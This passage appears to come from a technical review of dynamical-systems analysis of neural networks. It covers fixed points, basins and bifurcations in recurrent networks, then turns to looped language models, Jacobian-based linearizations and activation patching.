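The basin fraction adds information that eigenvalues lack, but it depends on where the samples come from. If we sample the self-exciting unit evenly between −3 and 3, the upper state's fraction is 50% at b = 0, 42% at b = −0.4 and 36% at b = −0.53, then drops to zero at the fold. Datseris and colleagues suggest that a fraction that shrinks smoothly to zero indicates a local bifurcation, while a sudden drop indicates a global one. This unit is a counterexample because its fraction drops suddenly at a fold, which is a local bifurcation. The distance from the stable state to the edge of its basin gives a better warning here, falling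 from 1.92 at b = 0 to 0.89 at b = −0.4 and 0.13 at b = −0.53. Global continuation can also track this distance.

### Basins and errors in an echo state network

Datseris and colleagues applied the method to a 500-unit echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights and leaves the rest random. The task was a 2-bit version of the memory task described earlier, so the network had to distinguish four memories. They varied the spectral radius of the random recurrent weight matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue magnitude, and retrained the output weights at each value.

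They also tracked excitability thresholds, the smallest input perturbations that move the network from one attractor to another. If a threshold is too low, the network can switch memories by mistake, and if it is too high, a genuine input pulse may fail to cause a switch.

The error was lowest where the only attractors were fixed points (exactly one for each of the four memories), their basins were all fairly large and similar in size, and the thresholds were neither very low nor very high.

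At other spectral radii, at least one condition failed. Below 0.4, the network had many additional attractors, some periodic. Near 1, the number of attractors was again wrong and the thresholds were lower. Between 1.1 and 1.2, the network again had four fixed points, but some transitions needed only a tiny perturbation and others a relatively large one, and the error was above its minimum. In this range, counting fixed points would have suggested a good memory device, and only the thresholds indicated a problem.

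Datseris and colleagues say the analysis shows exactly why the error is lowest where it is. The evidence is weaker than that, because all three conditions varied together as the spectral radius changed. Finding out which ones matter would require changing the thresholds while holding the number of attractors and their basin sizes fixed.

### What global continuation can miss

The chance that n sampled states all miss an attractor is again (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is now its basin fraction. If f is 0.1%, 100 states have less than a 10% chance of finding it. The chance of finding it rises over a long sweep, because each parameter value brings new samples and the seeds preserve an attractor once the search has found it. With 100 new states at each of 50 values, it exceeds 99% if the attractor exists throughout and its basin stays the same size. In a mechanical system with impacts, Datseris and colleagues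 found an attractor that an earlier study had missed with ordinary continuation. It had a small basin, and its branch didn't connect to the ones the earlier study had followed.

The opposite error is to report an attractor that doesn't exist. If the self-exciting unit's input is 0.001 beyond the critical value and each simulation lasts only 50 time constants, the basin map can show the ghost as an attractor with a sizable basin. Longer simulations reduce this risk but require more computation for every sample.

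The amount of computation also depends on how the analyst maps the basins. The cell-based version can become very slow for networks with hundreds of units. Grouping by statistics avoids this, but the analyst has to know beforehand which statistics distinguish the attractors. To cover every combination of several parameters, the analyst has to test a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

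Global continuation doesn't find unstable states. Datseris and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because such states are hard to observe in practice. It matters more for explaining a network, because an analyst needs the saddles to understand why a threshold has fallen. Ordinary continuation can find the saddles if the analyst starts it from the attractors that global continuation finds. Datseris and colleagues combined the two methods this way in a model of predators and prey.

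## Fixed points that a network has but does not use, and inputs that keep moving

Even a complete list of a network's fixed points wouldn't show which of them the network uses. In the 3-bit memory network, the stable points store the memories, but another network could perform the same task with fixed points that store nothing. The search for fixed points also holds the input constant, while in most tasks the input keeps changing.

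### Networks trained to avoid the usual solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for networks that solve well-known tasks in unusual ways. The first task was the 3-bit memory task. In the second, an integration task, the network had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a context cue selected. In the third, it had to remember an angle during a delay and then report it.

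For each task, they trained 40 ordinary networks of 128 units, ten at each of four scales of random starting weights. These networks consistently learned the solutions known from earlier studies.

They then trained further networks with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones:

loss = task error + λS

Here λ is 0.05 and S is a similarity score. To compute S, Qian and Pehlevan run both networks on the same trials and remove the part of the activity that drives the output, because all networks that solve the task must share it. They then find the linear formula that best reconstructs the old network's remaining activity from the new network's. S is the share of the old network's remaining activity that the formula captures.

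S measures how well the new activity predicts the old. If a network copied the old solution and added a large amount of irrelevant activity, the copy would still reconstruct the old activity perfectly. If S instead measured how well the old activity predicts the new, the irrelevant activity would push the score toward zero even though the mechanism was the same.

For each task, they trained one network to differ from an ordinary reference network and a second to differ from both.

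| Task | Ordinary networks | First penalized network | Second penalized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | A line of slow points for each context | Oscillations, with unstable fixed points that don't store the total | Faster oscillations, also with unstable fixed points |
| 3-bit memory | A stable point for each memory, with saddles between them | No stable point at any memory | A fixed point at each memory, none of them stable |
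| Angle memory | A ring of slow points | A line of unstable points, with activity that rotates during the delay | Oscillations around unstable points, with poor performance |

The second penalized 3-bit network has a fixed point at each corner of the cube, as an ordinary network does, so a plot of its fixed points would be easy to misread. Only the eigenvalues show that these points can't hold a memory.

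The unstable points may still matter in another way, since Qian and Pehlevan attribute the oscillations to them. They compare their networks to a theory in which the brain stores memories in the phase difference between two oscillations. A simple system shows how this could work. Let two oscillators have radii r₁ and r₂ and angles θ₁ and θ₂:

dr₁/dt = r₁ − r₁³, dθ₁/dt = ω
dr₂/dt = r₂ − r₂³, dθ₂/dt = ω

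Each oscillator settles onto a circle of radius 1 and rotates at the rate ω. The difference θ₁ − θ₂ never changes, so it can store an angle. The only fixed point is the state in which both radii are zero, and its eigenvalues are 1 + iω and 1 − iω, each occurring twice. They correctly give the speed of rotation but contain no information about the stored angle. (This memory is as fragile as a line attractor. If the two rates differ by 0.01, the stored angle drifts by 0.01 radians per unit of time.)

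Qian and Pehlevan also tested the networks under conditions that were rare or absent in training. Under the training conditions, the ordinary networks usually did better, and the penalized 3-bit networks made small visible errors. With very noisy input, the second penalized integration network was moderately more accurate than the ordinary ones, and it also handled longer trials. In the 3-bit task, most networks performed almost identically, but the second penalized network did moderately better at high noise. In the angle task, the first penalized network did clearly better when the noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, and clearly worse when the delay was short. The second never did better than the ordinary networks.

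These differences in behavior suggest that the penalized networks compute differently. But each comparison sets a single penalized network against 40 ordinary ones, so it doesn't show whether oscillating solutions in general resist noise better. The penalized networks show that a network can solve these tasks without storing information at fixed points or along slow manifolds. Because the penalty produced them, they don't show how often such solutions arise without it.

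### Why ordinary training keeps finding the same fixed points

The large survey by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, which found similar fixed points in 3-bit networks of different architectures, seems to show the opposite. The similarity held in two other tasks. Networks that produced sine waves had one slightly unstable fixed point for each input frequency, whatever their architecture, and networks that integrated a signal had an approximate line attractor. The architectures did differ in some details, such as the number of eigenvalues near 1 that the networks used to integrate. The simplest networks had one, while gated networks, in which learned signals control how much of the state each step overwrites, had many.

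Both results can be true because the survey shows which solutions ordinary training tends to reach, not all the solutions that exist. Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the networks in many ways but never rewarded one for differing from the others. If training from most starting weights leads to stable points, thousands of networks can agree even though other solutions exist. Qian and Pehlevan's 40 ordinary networks also agreed with one another.

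The agreement also depends on the task's details. Kurtkaya and colleagues obtained limit cycles instead of slow points by adding a short period after the response. The number of fixed points varies even among ordinary networks that remember an angle equally well.

Alternatively, the penalized networks may use the usual mechanism in distorted coordinates. The penalty only discourages linear resemblance, and the survey found that the geometry of activity can differ greatly between networks with the same arrangement of fixed points. In the 3-bit task, the eigenvalues are evidence against this, because no continuous, reversible change of coordinates can turn a stable point into an unstable one. This evidence is weaker for points that aren't exactly fixed, and some of the points may be ghosts, because Qian and Pehlevan included slow points with q up to 0.0005.

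The usual mechanism is therefore a good first guess for a network trained in the ordinary way on a well-studied task, but a weaker one for a brain, which learns differently. Qian and Pehlevan cite recordings in which the activity that holds a memory keeps changing during the delay.

### Testing whether the network uses a fixed point

Researchers can test whether a network uses a fixed point by disturbing the state and checking for the effect the explanation predicts. If a stable point stores a memory, small pushes in any direction should die out and leave the output intact. If a saddle controls the switch between two memories, pushing the state to one side or the other should determine which memory the network reaches, as it did in Sussillo and Barak's pulse test.

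Pushing the network at different times can distinguish a ring attractor from a rotating code. On a ring attractor, a given push along the ring changes the stored angle by about the same amount whenever it comes. In the two-oscillator system, a small push of size ε along the first oscillator's horizontal axis changes θ₁ by −ε sin θ₁, so the same push can raise the stored angle, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on when it comes.

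Qian and Pehlevan relied on trajectories, fixed points and eigenvalues instead of such pushes. Their results are reasonable evidence that the unstable points don't store the memories, since noise would soon drive the state away from those points. The results are weaker evidence about what else the points do, and Qian and Pehlevan write only that the integration network doesn't use its points "at least directly".

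A perturbation can also disrupt a network just by moving it into states it does not normally visit, so a convincing test needs a control, such as an equally large perturbation in an unrelated direction.

### Context words in sentiment networks

The networks that classify reviews as positive or negative keep a running verdict as a position along a line of slow points. In their sentiment study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this line with the input set to zero. In the linear system at one of its points h*, the state after T words is

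h(T) ≈ h* + Σ (J_rec)^(T−t) J_inp x(t)

where x(t) is the word at step t, J_rec is the Jacobian with respect to the state and J_inp is the Jacobian with respect to the input. Each word makes its own contribution, regardless of the other words. In this model, "not" can add something to the total, but it can't reverse the effect of "bad".

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studied what the line attractor model leaves out, using a gated network trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words in each review lowered the network's accuracy by about 4%, to nearly the level of a model that adds up a weight for each word. The network therefore uses word order, which the line attractor alone doesn't explain.

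They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, which changes the input Jacobian and so the effect of the next word. The state returns to the line within about five to ten words.

A two-variable example shows why an analysis at zero input misses this. Let s be the running verdict and m a short-lived memory of the word "not":

s(t+1) = s(t) + (1 − 2m(t)) v(t)
m(t+1) = 0.5 m(t) + n(t)

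The input v is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for other words. The input n is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. Without input, every state with m = 0 is a fixed point, and these states form a line attractor with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. Linearizing there gives s(t+1) = s(t) + v(t), which scores "not good" as +1. In the full system, "not" sets m to 1, and "good" then adds −1 to s.

With no input, this system is exactly linear, so a test of the linear approximation at zero input would find no error, however far the state was from the line. The approximation omits the term −2mv, which multiplies a state variable by an input and is therefore zero unless both are nonzero.

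Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for context words by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the states these words produced, and the deflections decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. The researchers then added terms like −2mv to the input Jacobian on the line. With three such terms, the formula reproduced 98% of the variation in the Jacobian across context words.

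Eigenvalues at the fixed points still explain part of the behavior. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained a network on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the next four. At fixed points on the line, they found one pattern that decayed very quickly and another that oscillated and decayed more slowly. In their examples, removing the fast pattern from the state eliminated the effect of "extremely", and removing the oscillating one eliminated the effect of "not". The linear system at zero input therefore shows how long a context word acts, but not how it changes the effect of the words that follow.

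When the state's component along three of these directions was removed at every step, the Yelp network stopped responding to "not" and "extremely" but continued to add up positive and negative words. Its accuracy fell about as much as it did when the words were shuffled. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect, so this is strong evidence that the network uses the original three for context.

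Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also used this insight to improve a much simpler model that adds up word weights. That model was 93.57% accurate on Yelp, compared with 95.84% for the gated network. Adding context effects that decay over time, along with extra emphasis at the start and end of each review, raised its accuracy to 95.63% and closed about 90% of the gap. These results don't extend to every architecture. A network without gates had no clear context directions and scored 92.96%, below the original word-weight model.

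Networks can also produce their outputs before they settle. In the Yelp network, the effect of a word takes about 50 steps to reach its final size, so the last words of a review have more influence on the output. Adding 50 blank steps at the end removed this emphasis and lowered test accuracy by only 0.05%.

The effect could be much larger in the command-sorting networks of Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, which have fewer stable points than command types. In every configuration they tested, the states at the ends of sentences still formed seven clusters, one per type. If such a network has no other attractors, the clusters can't all stay separate when it keeps running without input, so its answer must depend on where the words have moved the state by the end of the sentence.

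### Inputs that change too fast to follow

A steadily changing input can also carry a network away from its stable state, even if that state exists at every constant input. Consider

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

where L is the input and m is a positive constant. For any constant L, there is a stable fixed point at −L − √m and an unstable one at −L + √m. The eigenvalue at the stable point is always −2√m, so an analyst who checks every constant input will find no bifurcation and no warning of one.

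Now let L rise at a constant rate r. Both fixed points move downward at speed r, so it helps to measure the state in a frame that moves with them. With y = x + L, we get dy/dt = dx/dt + r, or

dy/dt = y² − m + r

If r is less than m, this equation has a stable point at −√(m − r). The state trails the moving stable point by a constant distance, √m − √(m − r). At r = m, the stable and unstable points of the moving frame merge. If r is greater than m, neither exists, and y grows without limit as long as L keeps rising.

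If L stops rising, the outcome depends on whether y has already passed √m, the unstable point when L is constant. For m = 1 and a state that starts at the stable point, the required change is as follows.

| Rate r | Total rise in L needed to lose the stable state |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | no rise is large enough |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| sudden jump | 2 |

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) call this rate-dependent tipping and give an example in a simple climate model. It is now usually called rate-induced tipping. According to *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021), it can happen even when the input changes much more slowly than the state returns to its stable point, if the position of that point is sensitive enough to the input. For example, replacing L with 100L in the equation lowers the critical rate from m to m/100 but leaves the eigenvalue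 unchanged.

The self-exciting unit with weight 2 can't lose its upper state this way. At x = 0.881 its velocity is b + 0.533, which is positive as long as the input b stays above −0.533. However quickly b changes within that range, the state can't cross 0.881 from above. But adding a second unit makes rate-induced tipping possible:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u − z
dz/dt = 0.1 (u − z)

The second unit, z, slowly copies the input u and cancels its effect on x. At any constant u, the network therefore has two stable states, with x at about 1.92 or −1.92, and both have eigenvalues of −0.83 and −0.1. If u falls steadily at rate r, z lags behind and x receives a net input that approaches −10r. If 10r exceeds 0.533, a long enough decline eliminates the upper state, and a memory stored there is lost. This happens when u falls at 0.06 per unit of time, but at 0.05 the memory remains however far u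 falls.

No published study seems to show rate-induced tipping in a trained memory or decision network, so its practical importance is unknown. *Position* (2026) reports no known attempt to capture such tipping with models that learn a system's dynamics from time series. Researchers could test a trained network for it by presenting the same change of input at several speeds and checking whether the network ends at the same attractor.

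### Attractors under a changing input

An analyst can look for stable responses to the whole input sequence instead of freezing the input. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) define the input-driven counterpart of an attractor as a sequence of states, one for each time step, that the network can follow under a given input and that draws in nearby states. The echo index is the number of such sequences. A network with an echo index of 2 can respond to the same input in two stable ways, depending on its starting state.

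Their simplest example is a single unit that follows

x(t+1) = tanh(1.01 x(t) + w u(t+1))

where u varies randomly between −1 and 1 and w sets its strength. Without input, the unit has stable points at about ±0.17 and can therefore store one bit. Each disappears when a constant input of about 0.0007 pushes against it. With w = 0.0006, the input never reaches this value, and the unit still has two stable responses. With w = 0.01, every starting state that Ceni and colleagues tried converged to the same response, which switched back and forth between the ghosts of the two stable points. With w = 0.05, the single response wandered around zero.

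At the two higher strengths, the unit's state eventually stops depending on where it started. An analyst who froze the input at its average would miss this. The average is zero in all three cases, so the analyst would find the same two stable points each time and conclude that the unit has a lasting memory.

Strong input can erase memories in larger networks too. Ceni and colleagues prove that a network has a single stable response when its input drives every unit strongly enough. Such input pushes the units onto the flat parts of their response curves, where differences between states shrink at every step.

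Memories found with a frozen input can survive when the input changes. In a two-unit example, the input switches randomly between two values, and the network has two stable points at each. Ceni and colleagues prove that every such input sequence gives two stable responses, one in the upper part of the state space and one in the lower. The frozen analysis therefore gives the correct number of memories, although the state keeps moving between the stable points of the two inputs. The boundary between the basins also moves at each step. In one simulation, two starting states that differed by 10⁻¹¹ stayed together for about 230 steps and then approached different responses.

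Ceni and colleagues also found two stable responses in a trained network of 500 units. The network received two continuously varying signals and had to copy one of them to its output. Occasional pulses indicated which signal to copy, so the network had to store which pulse came last. After training, the researchers turned off the pulses, left the signals on and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two moving responses, one for copying each signal.

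This is good evidence that a trained network can store a memory as a choice between two moving responses. The test covered one network and one input sequence, and it could have missed a rarer response.

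## What carries over to language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own weights, so layer l applies its own rule:

x(l+1) = F_l(x(l))

Layer 11 will generally change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, and the computation stops after the last layer. The layer-by-layer computation of such a model therefore has no fixed points, attractors, basins of attraction or bifurcations in the strict sense.

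Each layer still has a Jacobian, but its eigenvalues no longer describe long-run growth or decay. Take two layers with the Jacobians

[[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Two layers can each have a Jacobian whose only eigenvalue is 0.5, yet passing through both in turn can stretch some deviations about 4.5 times. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) treats each layer as one step of a dynamical system and finds that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians come in complex pairs, which it interprets as rotation. That figure alone is weak evidence about the effects of training. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 numbers per token, and a matrix of independent random numbers of that size would have about 99% complex eigenvalues.

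A looped language model repeats one block of layers, so it does have a single rule:

z(r+1) = F(z(r); e)

r counts the loops, and e is the prompt after initial processing. The prompt stays the same while the model loops, so holding the input constant is more realistic for this model than for a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. But each prompt gives a different rule with its own fixed points. A token's state also depends on the states of earlier tokens, which may still be changing.

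Some loops are too short for this kind of analysis. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, describe a 20-billion-parameter model that applies each layer twice before going on to the next, and two applications can't show whether a state converges. Loops that work on text have no Jacobian in the sense used here, because their state is a piece of text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), for example, feeds a model's output back in as input and edits the text to see how easily it leaves a "basin".

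### Looped models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. At each loop they measured how far the state was from its position after loop 128.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical loops in training | Prompt supplied again at each loop | Over 128 loops |
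|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | yes | converges |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | converges |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | yes | converges |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | drifts |

The distance has to reach zero at loop 128 whatever the model does, so the evidence for convergence is how early it levels off. In three models it leveled off within a few loops. Ouro kept drifting, although its steps also became small. Shrinking steps can still add up to a large distance. For example, if the step at loop r has length 1/r and all the steps point the same way, the step at loop 128 is under 1% of the first, but by loop 1,280 the state moves another 2.3 times the length of the first step.

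The same caution applies to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*. In it, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. In one of their own 100-million-parameter models, built on Huginn's design, 99.9% of tokens met this criterion within 64 loops, typically from loop 7 onward. The median change at loop 64 was 0.33%. They write that these measurements don't establish that the loop pulls all states together (global contraction).

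Some tokens do not settle to a fixed point. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, describes tokens whose states circle in orbits or drift steadily. Blayney and colleagues found that such tokens are rare and that their frequency depends on the prompt. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share was 0.14% with a long description of the assistant's personality and 0.05% with padding of the same length. The exact shares depend on thresholds they chose by inspecting trajectories.

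### One fixed point per layer

When the whole block reaches a fixed point, the state can still move inside the block. Suppose the block applies layers B₁ to B_k in order and returns the state X to itself:

B_k(… B₂(B₁(X)) …) = X

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides gives

B₁(B_k(… B₂(Y) …)) = Y

so Y is a fixed point of the same loop started at layer 2. The argument works for every layer, and the state repeats the same path through the block in each loop.

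For example, let the first layer turn x into 0.5x + 1 and the second turn x into 0.5x. The block's fixed point is 0.67, which the first layer moves to 1.33 and the second moves back to 0.67. Run alone, the first layer has a fixed point at 2 and the second at 0, so an analyst who looked for fixed points of the individual layers would find the wrong states.

Attention settles along with the state. In an attention layer, each token gives weights to the tokens before it and takes in information from them in proportion. Blayney and colleagues prove that between two loops

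change in attention weights ≤ (Bκ/√d) × change in state

where B is the largest size of the layer's input, κ the size of the matrices that compute the weights, and d their dimension. (This uses the best known constant for softmax, the function that turns scores into weights.) The bound depends on the input staying limited in size. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that attention has no such global bound when inputs can grow indefinitely, but the four looped models normalize the input to each attention layer.

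Stable attention patterns don't imply a stable state. Over the first eight loops, each of Ouro's layers had nearly the same attention pattern every time, even though the state was drifting. The patterns changed substantially at later loops, which a test limited to eight loops would have missed.

### What makes a loop converge

Supplying the prompt again at every loop seems to matter most for convergence. In 12-layer models with random weights, Blayney and colleagues found that doing so made the state converge under most arrangements of normalization, though not the one Ouro uses, and that no arrangement was stable without it.

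They explain this by splitting the update into a linear part and a remainder R:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

If the model doesn't supply the prompt again, A is the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues are all 1. In three trained retrofitted models, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A was between 0.45 and 0.52, so the linear part alone would converge.

For the full model, though, a magnitude below 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fixed point to be stable. The rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 2 tanh(x(t)) has A = 0.5, but small deviations from zero grow by a factor of 2.5 at each step. The rule x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 tanh(x(t)) has A = 1 and converges to zero from every starting point. Judging stability requires the Jacobian of the whole loop, including R.

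A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters in practice. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with A fixed to a single number, using at most 16 loops during training. With A = 0.25, the model's states and predictions remained stable up to 128 loops, whereas with A = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

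### Replacing the path with its endpoint

If a model reaches a fixed point, later computations should be able to use that point instead of the steps leading to it. Huang, Shi and colleagues test this with the keys and values that attention layers store for each token and reuse when processing later tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop. With five loops, their models store 12 sets, or 4 if only the final ones are kept.

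They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models with different rules for the number of loops and measured GSM8K accuracy with five loops:

| Number of loops in training | All sets stored | Final sets only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Varied around 5, as in Huginn | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Varied around 5, with learned frequencies | 50.3% | 47.9% |

The model that always ran five loops was as accurate as any other model with all its stored sets, but it lost more than half its accuracy without them. It evidently depends on intermediate states that differ from the final one. The varied models did not need those states. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the 29-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

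Huang, Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which the same replacement barely affected Huginn but made Ouro's accuracy collapse. They attribute the difference to Huginn's states approaching fixed points, which Ouro's do not. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

Training can also create fixed points without varying the number of loops. In 100-million-parameter models that always trained with five loops, computing gradients through all five led perplexity (a measure of prediction error) to rise by more than 25% when the model ran for 64 loops. Computing gradients through only the last two loops limited this rise to 2% or less, but in the version with random starting states it made perplexity at five loops about 8% higher. The same architecture can therefore learn the same task with or without usable fixed points.

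Some models use a fixed point by design. Those in *Solve the Loop* (2026) search for an approximate fixed point and read the output from it. But convergence doesn't guarantee a useful output. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a loop can be perfectly stable but useless because it attracts every state to the same point, whatever the prompt.

### Different starting states

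Blayney and colleagues and Huang, Shi and colleagues tested convergence on many prompts and with many more loops than in training, but neither group reports comparing several starting states for the same prompt. The companion study, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), also says that its evaluations did not directly measure this. A run that settles shows that a fixed point attracts its starting state, but the same prompt could have another attractor.

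Huginn's developers varied the starting state and reported the same fixed points, orbits and drifts each time. Huginn also starts from random states in training, so this is good evidence that these patterns don't depend on the starting state in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about states far outside the training distribution, which an intervention could produce.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, varied only the starting state, usually over a grid of 40,000 states in a random plane. They studied models that solved puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, including a 140-million-parameter Parcae language model they had tuned on arithmetic puzzles. On hard puzzles, a model could take very different numbers of loops to reach the same answer from nearly identical starting states. Maps of the loop counts had detail at ever smaller scales, like a fractal.

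Lai and colleagues call the areas on these maps basins, but the areas differ in how long states take to settle, not in which attractor they reach. The team traces the delays to saddles near almost correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit. The eigenvalues at the final answer describe only the last part of the approach, so they can't predict how long a state will spend near such saddles. The study also can't show how often a second attractor exists, because its statistics leave out planes where fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final solution.

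Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested where a local explanation holds in two puzzle-solving models. They took states already close to the solution, used the Jacobian there to identify a slowly decaying oscillation, and halved or removed it. The Jacobian accurately predicted how the rest of the state responded and how many loops the change saved. In the model where the oscillation alternates between two sides, removing it near the end left the answer unchanged, but repeatedly suppressing it before the answer had stabilized made the model perform worse. The Jacobian at the solution describes how the oscillation delays settling, but not what it contributes earlier.

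### Bifurcations in small looped transformers

The clearest evidence of bifurcations in looped transformers comes from networks much smaller than any language model. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks with 16 state variables to classify an input h as positive or negative and to hold that answer after the input was removed. All 15 networks in the main experiment were perfectly accurate on new examples.

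Kim then raised h and followed the fixed point for the decision that h opposed. Among ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, the fixed point met a saddle and disappeared in five, survived but lost stability to a rotating motion in one, and remained stable throughout the range tested in one. The other three networks had a single stable state. The linear part of the update had the same largest eigenvalue magnitude, 0.90, in every network, so it could not be used to predict which outcome would occur.

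Local analysis near the bifurcation gave accurate predictions in networks where the fixed point disappeared. Just past the critical input, the time needed to leave the ghost of the fixed point should equal π divided by the gap between 1 and the largest eigenvalue at the same distance before the critical input. Across seven networks, the product of this time and gap was 3.146 ± 0.017. In the network whose fixed point lost stability at h = 0.0386, the state kept moving near that point without settling, and the decision did not change until h reached about 0.0497.

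Lai and colleagues report a bifurcation during training. They trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of equations with eight unknowns, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, different starting states settled at different wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the share of correct answers rose abruptly and unstable directions appeared. This fits their explanation that stable wrong answers became saddles, although the counts of unstable directions alone don't show that any particular fixed point changed from stable to saddle.

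### A linear map that is exact at one input

Researchers can build linear explanations of a transformer's output at a given input, even though ordinary transformers have no fixed points to linearize around. James Golden showed in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) that a linear map can reproduce a model's output for one input exactly, apart from rounding error. The method works because each operation in these models has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden computes each matrix at the chosen input, holds it fixed, and combines the results into one linear map.

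A single unit shows why this exactness doesn't extend to nearby inputs. Many language models use units that multiply their input x by a gate σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 1 the gate is 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731x, but the tangent line there has slope 0.928.

| Input x | Actual output | Frozen map | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |
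| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 |

For a very small change in x, the tangent line gives the right change in output. The frozen map is off by about 21%, no matter how small the change in x is, because it omits the change in the gate. In an attention layer, a frozen map likewise omits any change in which tokens the model attends to.

It is also easy to construct a linear map that is exact at one input. For any nonzero input x₀ and output y₀, the matrix y₀x₀ᵀ/|x₀|² maps x₀ to y₀, whatever the model does elsewhere. Golden's map is more informative because it comes from the model's own operations. It can show how much each token contributed with the gates and attention weights held fixed, but not why the gates and weights took those values or what they would be for another prompt.

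### Jacobians averaged over many prompts

Another approach uses true derivatives and averages them over many prompts. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, computed the average Jacobian between pairs of layers from 1,000 passages of text. They applied this method to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, and to two looped models.

Over short distances, the Jacobians for different passages agree. Over longer distances, they increasingly point in different directions and cancel in the average, just as slopes of +1 and −1 average to zero. Across 39 layers of the ordinary transformer, the average map identified the model's top prediction only 2% of the time, although the concept of Italy could still be recovered for a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". This result limits how far one linear explanation can cover many prompts,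 but it doesn't show that the Jacobian for an individual prompt is poor.

In Ouro, the average map carried the concept within a loop but not from one loop to the next, even though both loops represented it. In Huginn, the map carried the concept across only about two loops. Convergence may be part of the reason. If each loop halves every deviation, only 6% of a deviation remains after four loops, so the Jacobian across them is small. Wang and Reid found that Huginn recomputes the concept from the prompt at every loop. The information can therefore persist at a fixed point that depends on the prompt, even when the linear map from earlier states is close to zero.

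### Gradient estimates of replacing an activation

Researchers often test what an activation does by replacing it with its value from another prompt and running the rest of the model. This is called activation patching. Testing thousands of activations separately takes thousands of runs, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

estimated change = (new activation − old activation) · gradient of the output

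The gradient estimate is a linear approximation at the old activation, and the replacement activation may be far away. Suppose a model divides its attention between two tokens, and the first gets the weight σ(s), where s is the difference between their scores. If a replacement moves s from 8 to −8, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. But the slope at 8 is only 0.00034, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 0.005, about half a percent of the true change.

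In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda compared attribution patching with actual replacements. Attribution patching outperformed the other fast methods they tried, but it could miss important activations when attention was saturated in this way, or when positive and negative effects canceled. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, instead of using their gradient, corrected the first problem. An analyst can use gradients to choose promising activations and then actually replace those. This checks the candidates but doesn't recover activations that the estimate wrongly ranked near zero.

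### Stable regions and sharp boundaries

Large replacements can also cross a boundary that the gradient doesn't reveal. In 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues described such boundaries in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They gradually moved an activation in the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, toward its value for another prompt. The output barely changed at first, then changed rapidly over a short distance. The stable regions between these boundaries became more distinct with training and in larger models, and similar prompts tended to fall within the same region.

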